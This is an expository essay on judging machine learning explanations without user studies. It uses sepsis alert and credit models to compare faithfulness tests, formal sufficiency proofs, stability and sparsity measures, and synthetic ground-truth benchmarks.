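# Evaluating the quality of machine learning explanations without human-subject studies

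## What makes an explanation good, and why judge it without users?

A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes an input, such as a patient's record, and returns an output, such as a risk score. Many models combine thousands or millions of numbers to do this, and nobody can tell by inspection why a given input led to a given output. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build methods that produce explanations. An explanation is any output meant to tell someone why a model produced a result or how it works. Although explanations are meant for people, researchers judge most of them without testing them on people.

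Sepsis alerts illustrate what such a judgment involves. Sepsis is a whole-body inflammatory response that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives, so some hospitals use models to check patients' records for signs of it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes one of these models, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Each alert comes with a page that lists the measurements in the model with their values and marks the most important ones with a star. To choose them, the software replaces a measurement's value with the population average, records how much the predicted risk changes, and stars the measurements that change it most. Clinicians see the stars but not the sizes of these changes.

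### Three questions about one list

Suppose the page marks lactate and heart rate with stars. The explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, meaning that the score depends on those two measurements. It is plausible if it looks right to a doctor or fits what doctors already believe about sepsis. It is useful if a doctor who sees the stars performs a stated task, such as deciding whom to treat first, better than a doctor who gets only the alert.

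A sensible method can still produce an unfaithful explanation. One such method replaces each reading with its average, one at a time, and marks the reading as important if the model's output changes. If a model raises an alarm when either of two readings is abnormal, and a patient has both, the alarm stays on whichever one is replaced. The method therefore marks neither reading as important, although together they are the whole reason for the alarm.

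An explanation can remain plausible despite that kind of failure. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), warns against treating plausibility and faithfulness as one property, and a second sepsis alert shows why. The Epic Sepsis Model, which health systems around the world have deployed, reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the figure fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. The model had largely learned to detect the clinicians' suspicion rather than the physiology. If a list beside its alerts starred temperature, heart rate and lactate, doctors would find the list plausible, but it would misdescribe how the model worked.

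A list of the features that most influence a sepsis model might be faithful to the model and still have "blood culture ordered" at the top. That would look wrong as a sign of sepsis, since doctors order the culture because they already suspect it. It wouldn't help anyone at the bedside, but it could be the most useful item on the list for a hospital deciding whether to buy the model. This case is hard to reconcile with *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024), which holds that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, and intelligible to be useful. Those requirements suit a doctor treating a patient better than someone auditing the model.

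Experiments also show that faithfulness and plausibility can differ. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) compared ways of training models to resist misleading shortcuts in their data. Some methods improved the plausibility of the models' explanations more consistently than their measured fidelity. Another made models more robust to a shortcut while the fidelity score fell.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg construct a case in which a program "explains" a model's answers by highlighting words in the input text. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Readers trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights describe nothing in the model. In the sepsis example, the program would star random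 vital signs beside true alarms and the patient's room number beside false ones. This is far-fetched, because the program would need a way to tell which alarms were false. Still, any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right would help users a little, regardless of how the model worked.

More often, explanations disappoint by changing nothing. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a blood-pressure drug for sepsis patients described on a screen. In some trials the doctors saw a dose suggested by an AI system, and in others the same kind of suggestion came with a list of the features that mattered most. The suggestion alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what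 doctors prescribed unaided, and the suggestion with an explanation shifted it by 85. Several doctors remarked that the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible, and doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the advice more closely. Sepsis dosing has no agreed right answer, so the experiment measured the advice's influence and not its benefit, but it gives little reason to think the lists added much to that influence.

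Henry and colleagues found a similar pattern when they interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS. Some wrongly believed that the model checked each measurement against a fixed threshold, and few had time to explore the feature importances. They still valued the system as a second check. An alert can therefore be useful even when few people read its explanation, which complicates any study that measures the two together. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied an alert that shows nurses the model's top reasons. After two emergency departments introduced it, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted would have died without it. No group of nurses got the alert without the reasons, so the study cannot show whether the reasons contributed.

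Such gaps are typical in this area of medicine. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of sepsis models in intensive care, found 64 studies that included explanations. The highlighted predictors were often clinically plausible, but few of the studies showed how the explanations would change what a clinician does.

### The forms an explanation can take

A starred list is one kind of explanation, and the tests that suit it do not always suit other kinds. All of them start with a model *f* that turns an input *x* into an output *f(x)*. An input feature is one piece of information in *x*, such as a lactate level, a pixel or a word.

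A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. TREWS computes such numbers and hides them behind its stars; with images, researchers usually draw them as a heatmap. A popular method called SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It averages the change that a feature makes to the output over all the orders in which the features could join the calculation. The contributions φ then add up exactly:

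*f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ*

where φ₀ is a baseline output and each other φ belongs to one feature.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's output. For example, the model would not have raised an alert if the patient's lactate had been 1.5 instead of 4. This explains the model's behavior and does not imply that lowering the patient's lactate would cure the patient.

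Other methods train a second, simpler model to imitate the first. This second model may be a short set of if-then rules or a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. People read it as an explanation of the original.

A written reason is an explanation in ordinary sentences. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a text generator trained on human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible prose, but not necessarily faithful prose. Well-written explanations are not necessarily useful either. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) took a method whose written explanations had been rated highly for quality and applied it to forecasts of a household's electricity use. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, though they did raise confidence. The experiment used language models in place of human readers, so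 it is weak evidence about human users.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) sorts explanations into 14 types by the form of the output. Feature importance scores were the most common type in the papers reviewed, and most methods explained single predictions rather than the model as a whole.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the standard classification of evaluations, which orders them by how closely they resemble real use.

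Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task, or part of it. For a sepsis alert, that means testing with doctors and patients, or at least with doctors and realistic cases. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other people help with the same task.

Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, use an explanation to predict the model's output (forward simulation), or work out what change to the input would produce a different output (counterfactual simulation). These experiments are cheaper, but their results may not hold for the real task.

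Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no participants. The researcher computes a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the one that matters. The proxy might be the number of branches in a decision tree, or the drop in a model's score when the researcher deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest. Some proxies use human knowledge indirectly, for instance by comparing an explanation with an ontology, a formal list of a domain's concepts and the relations between them.

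Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this last approach most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of explanation. If an experiment had shown that doctors decide better with short starred lists than with long ones, a developer could fairly compare two new methods by the length of their lists. Without that result, the comparison would show only which method produces the shorter list. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow evaluation without people when a method is still immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

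### How often do people take part?

By one much-cited count, papers on explainable AI rarely include a human study. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research literature. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 contained terms that suggested human involvement in the evaluation. Three people scored each of the 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found a human study in 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

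The 0.7% figure depends heavily on how Suh and colleagues searched. They searched only titles and abstracts, and required a word such as "human" or "user" right before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Because "study" is not on the list, the search would miss an abstract that reports "a user study with 40 nurses" unless another phrase in it matched. They did not read the other 18,001 papers, and counted all of them as having no human study. They also left out workshop papers, review articles and anything not in English.

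Abstracts can also omit the user study. Screeners for *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) kept papers that never mentioned a user study if the reported results suggested one. Nora Smith, one of Suh's co-authors, concedes in an MIT Lincoln Laboratory article that deciding whether a paper used human evaluators "gets messy real fast".

Other counts are higher. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Nauta and colleagues looked at 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, and one in five evaluated it with users. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise their figure only to 7%, but one in five is well above that. The populations differ,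 since a search for "explainable AI" in abstracts also finds papers that merely apply an existing method. The 0.7% is best read as a lower bound, but on either count most papers include no evaluation with users.

A third of the papers in Nauta's review offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that look reasonable. Others computed some measure of quality, and many such measures exist. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, gathered 362 publications on evaluation without people and sorted their measures into 41 groups.

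### The case for leaving people out, and the case against

The obvious reason to judge explanations without users is the effort that user studies take. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, researchers ran sepsis cases in a simulation suite with a patient mannequin and an experimenter playing the bedside nurse. Three doctors designed the six cases and piloted them on colleagues. Repeating all this for every setting of an algorithm would be impractical. Nauta and colleagues cite the observation that small parameter changes can generate thousands of different explanations, far too many to test in human studies. They also collect complaints that user studies are hard to replicate or compare, that crowdsourcing platforms pay participants badly, and that testing too early can cause a promising idea to be abandoned.

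Another objection, raised by several researchers in Nauta's survey, is that user studies favour simple explanations close to what participants expected over those that better reflect the model. For example, a clinician interviewed in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* looked at SHAP values for a heart patient and approved of the top feature, saying "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Such agreement is evidence that the explanation is plausible, but the clinician would have approved of it just as warmly if the model had been using something else.

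Suh and colleagues reject the practical objections to user studies. They treat an explanation as a signal, which has not succeeded until someone confirms that the recipient understood it, and they compare an untested explanation to a drug sold on the strength of simulations and mouse trials. They also argue that difficulty in recruiting a representative sample doesn't justify skipping user studies, because researchers already accept benchmark datasets that are also unrepresentative. Their argument is strong where the claim is that an explanation helps people. Even Dembinsky and colleagues, who review only measures without participants, call human evaluation the gold standard for that claim. But a user study must be well designed to support it. Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies lacked a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations, which makes it hard to tell whether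 the content of an explanation had any effect.

More and better user studies would not establish whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Suppose the sepsis page stars the patient's postcode. The model may rely on the postcode, in which case the explanation is right and the model is bad, or the model may be fine and the explanation method wrong. The doctor sees the same star in both cases. A sensible-looking star is just as ambiguous, since a faulty method may be hiding a faulty model. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that this confusion can make users lose trust in a good model or, worse, trust a bad one more.

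Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring users' performance instead of asking their opinion does not solve the problem, as the highlighted commas showed. To evaluate faithfulness, an explanation should be tested against the model.

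## Can tests on the model show that an explanation is faithful?

A researcher can run a model on any input, including invented patient records. Most tests of faithfulness depend on this. The researcher alters the features that an explanation picks out, runs the model again, and compares the change in its output with the change expected if the explanation is correct.

### Removing features, or removing everything else

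Suppose an explanation picks out a set of features R, such as the starred measurements on a sepsis alert. With a feature attribution, R is usually the few features that have the highest numbers. Let *f(x)* be the model's score for the output in question. Comprehensiveness is the drop in that score when the researcher removes R from the input:

*comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)*

A large drop counts in the explanation's favour, because it means that the model was relying on something in R. Sufficiency is the drop when the researcher removes everything except R:

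*sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)*

The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a smaller drop is better, so an explanation with a sufficiency of 0 is perfectly sufficient. DeYoung and colleagues introduced both measures in 2020 for models that classify text, and researchers still use them. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) computes them for language models with the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the words, so the result depends less on any single cut-off.

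The two demands can conflict even in a very small model. Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and returns the larger one, so *f = max(x₁, x₂)*. This is the formula for the sepsis alarm that goes off when either of two readings is abnormal. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Suppose also that a feature is removed by setting it to 0, and that the explanation is "x₁". With x₁ alone, the model returns max(1, 0) = 1, so sufficiency is 0, a perfect result. Without x₁, the model returns max(0, 1) = 1, so comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst result possible here.

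Neither number is a mistake. x₁ is enough to produce the output, and the output does not depend on x₁ as long as x₂ is there. A third input with a small effect of its own turns the conflict into an outright reversal. Let *f = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.2x₃*, with the input (1, 1, 1) and an output of 1.2:

| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.2 | 0 |
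| x₃ | 1.0 | 0.2 |

"x₁" scores best on sufficiency and "x₃" scores best on comprehensiveness, so a developer choosing between two explanation methods would pick a different one depending on the test.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the names of the features. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, also tests the numbers in a feature attribution. If the numbers φ are right, they should predict how much the output changes when the input does. The researcher draws a random change I, subtracts it from the input, and squares the gap between prediction and result:

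*infidelity = E[(φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²]*

The term φ·I is the predicted change, which is the sum of each feature's number times the amount that feature changed. The square brackets hold the observed change, and E is the average over many draws. The best possible score is zero.

For the two-input model, the best attribution depends on which removals the researcher draws. If the researcher removes one input at a time, the output never changes, and the best attribution is (0, 0), which implies that neither input matters. If the researcher always removes both together, the output falls by 1, so any two numbers that add up to 1 are perfect and (0, 0) does badly. If the three removals are equally likely, the best attribution is (⅓, ⅓), with an infidelity of 1/9, while SHAP's (½, ½) scores 1/6. No attribution reaches 0 in that case, because one number per feature cannot show that either input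 is enough on its own.

The winning attribution has a general formula. As Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, recount, Yeh and colleagues showed that it is a least-squares fit to the observed changes:

*φ\* = E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))]*

Anyone who knows the distribution of changes in advance can compute an explanation that ranks first. A low infidelity score is good evidence that an explanation is faithful for the kind of change the researcher sampled, but much weaker evidence for other kinds.

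### Why the criteria disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that all three measures can conflict on a single prediction. Their model has four on-off features and a score of 20 when all are on. They compare three attributions that differ in which two features come out on top:

| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
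|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure puts a different explanation first. The model is not a freak, either: switching a feature on never lowers its score.

To locate the conflict, Shanklin and colleagues break each measure down into the altered inputs it uses, which model response counts as favourable, and how it combines many responses into one number. Eight published measures fit this scheme. Comprehensiveness and similar measures check whether disturbing the chosen features changes the output. Sufficiency and similar measures check whether the output stays the same when only the chosen features are kept, or when the others are changed. Infidelity is one of the measures that check whether attribution scores track changes in the output.

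According to Shanklin and colleagues, the measures test different claims about the model. All of them use agreement with the model's behaviour as their standard, and each computes its own quantity exactly, so the differences come neither from conflicting meanings of "faithful" nor from imprecise measurement of a single quantity. For example, an explanation that lists only "x₁" could mean that the output depends on x₁ or that x₁ is enough for the output, and the list does not show which. Shanklin and colleagues therefore recommend deciding what the explanation is supposed to tell its reader, choosing a measure that tests that claim, and publishing the choice with the reasons for it.

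Sarpong and Commey instead advise reporting several diverse measures and the disagreements among them. They cite a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues that found that popular measures correlate only weakly, so the best method on one is often the worst on another. Reporting several measures makes it harder to report only the most flattering one, but it leaves the reader with conflicting numbers. Averaging them would be worse, because the average of a sufficiency score and a comprehensiveness score does not test any claim a reader might take from the explanation.

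Shanklin and colleagues apply their own advice to credit refusals. Lenders in the United States must tell a rejected applicant the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using a variant of SHAP to divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the factors, then naming those with the largest shares. The purpose of the notice can guide the choice of reference. A comparison with someone who barely qualified, like one in the official interpretation of the rules, is more useful to an applicant who wants to know where she fell short. The bank's illustration instead used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every predictor.

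Knowing an explanation's purpose helps less in choosing a measure when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy card use raise the risk score by 4, but only in combination, while a past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The bank's method assigns 2 each to credit history and card use, so a notice with room for two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting the card use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the card-use entry was an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but it would give no weight to either of two bad factors when each is enough to trigger the same penalty, as with max(x₁, x₂). Shanklin and colleagues do not fully resolve this, because their method sometimes leaves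 more than one measure to choose from.

### What takes the place of a missing feature

Few models accept missing inputs, so to "remove" a lactate reading, a researcher has to replace it with another value, such as zero, the population average or another patient's reading. In a photograph, the replacement might be grey or a blur. If the average patient had x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, replacing features with averages would never change the output of the two-input model, and every explanation of it would score 0 on comprehensiveness.

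Attributions themselves depend on this choice. Integrated Gradients is a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline input to the real one. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Sturmfels and colleagues in which changing the baseline from zero to the mean could flip the sign of most features' contributions. Sarpong and Commey don't consider this a fault if researchers state the baseline and don't present the result as the only correct one, because different baselines answer different questions. That seems right, but the baseline has to answer a question that users of the explanation have. TREWS substitutes the population average, which explains why a patient's risk differs from an average patient's, but a doctor on the morning round may want to know why it has changed since yesterday.

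Replacement also creates inputs unlike any real ones, such as a patient with a lactate of zero and every other sign of septic shock. If the model's score drops on such a record, the cause may be the missing evidence or a combination of values that never appeared in training. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The researcher deletes the top-ranked features throughout the dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and compares its loss of accuracy with the loss after deleting features at random. Because the new model is trained on data with these gaps, records that contain them are no longer unlike its training data.

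Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests, though the retraining takes a lot of computation. Another drawback is that the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining. Suppose two blood measurements carry the same information and the original model uses only one of them. After the researcher deletes that one, the new model learns from the other, so accuracy stays about the same and a correct explanation gets a bad score.

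Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object on principle to tests that alter inputs. SHAP and LIME both work by altering inputs; LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for randomly varied copies of the record. A test that also alters inputs therefore partly measures how closely it resembles the method being tested. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, make the same complaint about LIME and tests that delete features in order of importance. Altered inputs also leave room for fraud, because a lender could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but treats fairly the artificial ones that an explanation method generates.

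Rawal and colleagues propose an alternative, AXE, which scores an explanation by how well its top features predict the model's output across real data. They report that it detects explanations that an adversary has manipulated to hide a model's use of a protected characteristic. However, a feature can predict a model's output without helping to produce it. If postcode tracks income, postcode will predict the decisions of a model that uses income and ignores postcode. AXE avoids the unnatural inputs, but without them it is hard to tell apart features that always vary together.

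### Scrambling the weights

All of these tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test that replaces a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random numbers. This destroys whatever the network had learned, so an explanation that stays the same afterwards cannot have been describing the trained weights.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes two tests. In the first, the researcher randomises the weights one layer at a time and compares the heatmaps before and after, for example by the rank correlation between their pixels. In the second, the researcher trains another model on the same data with shuffled labels and checks that its heatmaps differ from the original model's. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two heatmap methods that had done well on other measures, were insensitive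 to the weights and the training data.

Passing the test does little to show that an explanation is faithful. Sarpong and Commey call it necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program that generated new random importance scores for each model would pass, because its output would change completely whenever the weights did.

Failure is also harder to interpret than it first appeared. Manna and Sett cite several later papers, including one by Yona and Greenfeld, that found confounding factors in the test. The picture itself may be one. If a photograph shows a white bird on a black background, heatmaps from the trained and the scrambled network may both highlight the bird because there is nothing else to highlight. The network's architecture may be another. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) tested heatmaps from a completely randomised network by deleting the pixels they ranked highest, and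 these heatmaps still did slightly better than random noise. So the architecture has some influence before any training, and some resemblance after scrambling is to be expected.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges such shortcomings and uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic, which is about as much as the test can support. There is serious reason to doubt a method whose heatmaps hardly change under scrambling, but a method whose heatmaps change by 80% is not necessarily more faithful than one whose heatmaps change by 60%. Manna and Sett know of no test that is both necessary and sufficient for faithfulness, and it is hard to see how anyone would validate one without a model in which researchers have planted the correct explanation.

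### Proving that a set of features is enough

Removal tests try a handful of altered inputs. A formal explanation covers every altered input within a stated range. A set of features S is a sufficient explanation of the input x if

*the model's answer for x′ equals its answer for x, for every x′ that matches x on S and differs from x by at most ε elsewhere.*

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way of finding such a set. The method starts with all the features, which are trivially sufficient, and removes them one at a time. After each removal it runs a verifier, a program that either proves that the answer cannot change or finds a case in which it does. The feature stays out if the proof succeeds and is put back if it fails. After one pass through the features, the set is minimal, meaning that removing any other feature would break the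 guarantee.

When this procedure is applied to an alarm that sounds if max(x₁, x₂) exceeds 0.5, with readings that can range from 0 to 1, the result depends on which reading the program tries to discard first. If it starts with x₁, it discards x₁ and must then keep x₂, and if it starts with x₂, it keeps x₁ instead. Both proofs are valid, but neither tells the reader that the other reading was just as good. A proof of sufficiency therefore doesn't resolve the conflict with comprehensiveness. Programs that discard features in bulk to save time face the same problem. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) note in *FAME* that two features may each be irrelevant alone yet critical together, so their program calculates a bound on the joint effect of a whole batch before discarding it.

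Formal methods also show how much sampling can miss. Bassan and colleagues ran their verifier on sets of features from Anchors and SIS, two methods that search for sufficient sets by trying random variations. Most of the sets did not guarantee the model's answer. On images of handwritten digits, 25% of the sets from Anchors and 22% of those from SIS were sufficient. The figures were 17% and 6% on traffic signs, and 3% and zero on small photographs of animals and vehicles. This standard is strict, because the two methods aim only for sets that are nearly sufficient, and a single rare counterexample counts as failure.

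Guaranteeing that an explanation is faithful can take a lot of computing time. Verifying one candidate set for a neural network is NP-complete, so in practice the running time can grow very quickly with the size of the network, and the standard search needs one verification per feature. That search took an average of 23,504 seconds, or six and a half hours, to explain one traffic sign. Bassan and colleagues cut this to under three hours by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network, built so that any proof about it also holds for the original. Boumazouza and colleagues use looser bounds that are faster to compute. On a different traffic-sign network, they needed 7.4 seconds where an earlier program took 185, and they produced the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder than finding a minimal one. *Unifying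 Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that it is NP-hard even for a decision tree, and that for neural networks it belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is even harder.

What comes out is often too big to read. The 7.4-second explanations contained 322 features on average, and for two digit networks the minimal sets averaged 114 and 224 of the image's 784 pixels. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) concedes that formal explanations can be significantly larger than a human decision-maker can understand. One way to shrink them is to settle for a high probability. In the version that *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) sets out, S only has to satisfy

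*Pr(same answer | the features in S keep their values) ≥ δ*

where δ = 1 is the strict guarantee and a smaller δ tolerates exceptions. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) lets the user cap the number of features and then looks for the set with the lowest error under that cap. But a probability requires a distribution of inputs, and with it the question of which altered inputs should count comes back.

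Even the strict guarantee covers only small changes to the input. Boumazouza and colleagues allowed each pixel of a digit to vary by 0.05, and each pixel of a traffic sign by 0.01. Many predictions cannot change within so small a range, so the empty set is a sufficient explanation for them. In the alarm example, with both readings at 1 and ε = 0.1, the alarm sounds however the readings vary within that range, so neither needs to be held fixed. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore averaged their results only over images whose classification was not already secure against such changes. Their proofs show which pixels, if held fixed, keep the classification from changing when the other pixels are slightly disturbed. This is useful to an engineer worried about tampering, but it does not quite explain why the network classified the image as a seven.

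A guarantee over all possible inputs would come closer to showing that an explanation is faithful, though it is again intractable to check in general. Requiring one can also produce too many explanations. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring constraints between features, such as that no patient is both newborn and retired, may lead to a very large number of redundant explanations.

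Checking a set of features only against the records in a dataset is fast, since the time grows in proportion to the number of records, but it can produce contradictory explanations. If every patient with high lactate in a sample set off the alarm and no patient with a slow pulse did, then high lactate counts as a sufficient reason for an alarm and a slow pulse as a sufficient reason for no alarm, yet the next patient may have both. In *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) prove that no method working from a sample can always supply an explanation made of the input's own features while also ruling out such contradictions and leaving out every feature that the sample shows to be superfluous.

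### Stability and sparsity

Evaluations often report how stable and how sparse the explanations are, next to the tests of faithfulness. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, altered each record 20 times by small amounts and recorded the average and the largest change in the explanation. For sparsity they converted each feature's number into its share p of the total and computed the entropy:

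*complexity = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)*

This is 0 when one feature gets all the credit, about 0.69 when the credit is split equally between two features, and larger when it is spread more widely.

An alert that starred lactate for every patient, whatever the model, would score perfectly on stability and sparsity but fail the weight-scrambling test. This is a good reason never to report those two scores on their own.

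An unstable explanation can still be faithful. The max model, for example, outputs 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but it responds only to small changes in x₁ at the first point and only to small changes in x₂ at the second. A correct description of this local behaviour has to switch from one feature to the other, and a stability score would penalise that switch. Averaging explanations over neighbouring inputs smooths out such switches. Sarpong and Commey report a result by Yeh and colleagues that this averaging makes an attribution more stable and, under certain conditions, does not worsen its infidelity. However, the smoothed explanation describes the model's average behaviour on inputs similar to a patient's, which may differ from its behaviour for that patient.

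For the max model at (1, 1), the attribution (1, 0) gets a better sparsity score than (½, ½), even though it gives no credit to the second input, which would have produced the same output by itself. The scores also depend heavily on the data. Pereira and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and simple feature removal on 32 datasets, and the quality of the explanations seemed to depend mainly on how complex each dataset was and how its features were distributed. A method may therefore look sparse and stable on one hospital's records but not on another's.

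## What can be learned from models whose correct explanation is known?

When two tests of faithfulness disagree about an ordinary model, the correct explanation isn't known, so nobody can check which test is right. Some researchers therefore construct cases in which they fix the correct explanation in advance, then check whether an explanation method recovers it.

How much of a model's correct explanation researchers know depends on how they build the test case. Someone studying sepsis alerts could invent patient records and label a patient septic whenever lactate is above 2. She would know the rule behind the labels, but a model trained on them might learn a different rule. She could instead add a meaningless code to the records of most septic patients and confirm that the trained model reacts to it, which would give her one known cause of its behaviour. To know the whole computation, she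 could set every weight of a small network by hand instead of training it.

### Invented data

Researchers call invented data of this kind synthetic. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a typical recent example, places circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?* and treats the shape's pixels as the correct heatmap. The reasoning is that the background does not predict the label, so a trained model will rely on the shape.

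Even a model that makes no mistakes can break that assumption. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both relevant to the label. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A heatmap that left the centre blank would have been faithful to the network but scored as wrong against the answer key.

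So the researcher has to check what the model learned. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, did this with 50,000 real molecules and seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a molecule contains boron or has more than four rings. Explicit rules determine the answers, so the responsible atoms are known. After training networks on these questions, they replaced the responsible atoms with carbon. For the best type of network, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect) fell from 99.8 to 0 for boron and from 99.3 to 8.6 for indole, a double ring, so the network clearly needed those atoms. For a list of 480 patterns that cause false alarms in drug screening, the score fell only from 94 to 40, so the atoms marked as responsible are a less reliable standard for judging explanations on that question.

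Proszewska and colleagues then scored explanation methods in two ways. For molecules that contain the pattern, the score measures how well a method ranks the responsible atoms above the others, and 0.5 is chance. For molecules without the pattern, no atom should stand out, and the score is the share of molecules in which none does. Guided backpropagation, which had proved insensitive to the weights of image networks, was the best at finding patterns, with a score of 0.87. But it scored only 0.41 on molecules without them, because it picked out atoms in most of those molecules anyway. PGMExplainer, which was designed for networks of this kind, scored 0.76 on molecules with the pattern and 0.98 on those without.

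The low scores on molecules without the pattern are harder to interpret than the others. The rule for boron does not single out any atom in a boron-free molecule, but the network's output may still be more sensitive to some atoms than to others. A heatmap that accurately showed these differences in sensitivity would be counted as wrong under the rule.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid that problem by deriving the key from the trained model. They use cartoon birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings, delete one part at a time, and record how the model's output changes. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble ones the model was trained on. On silhouettes of these birds, none of six explanation methods scored above 0.38 for similarity to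 the key, where 1 is a perfect match.

An answer key made this way comes from a removal test, so, like other such tests, it gives higher scores to methods that resemble it. For data in tables, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lower one feature by a hundredth and record the change in output. The plain gradient, which measures the effect of very small changes, scored 0.98, compared with 0.64 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for LIME.

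### Planted shortcuts and triggers

Planting a known cause in the data reveals less of the correct explanation, but with more certainty. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added words to text data as shortcuts to the label. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, the protocol includes verifying that the trained model uses the shortcut before checking whether an attribution method ranks those words near the top. Some of the most popular method configurations did poorly even with simple shortcuts.

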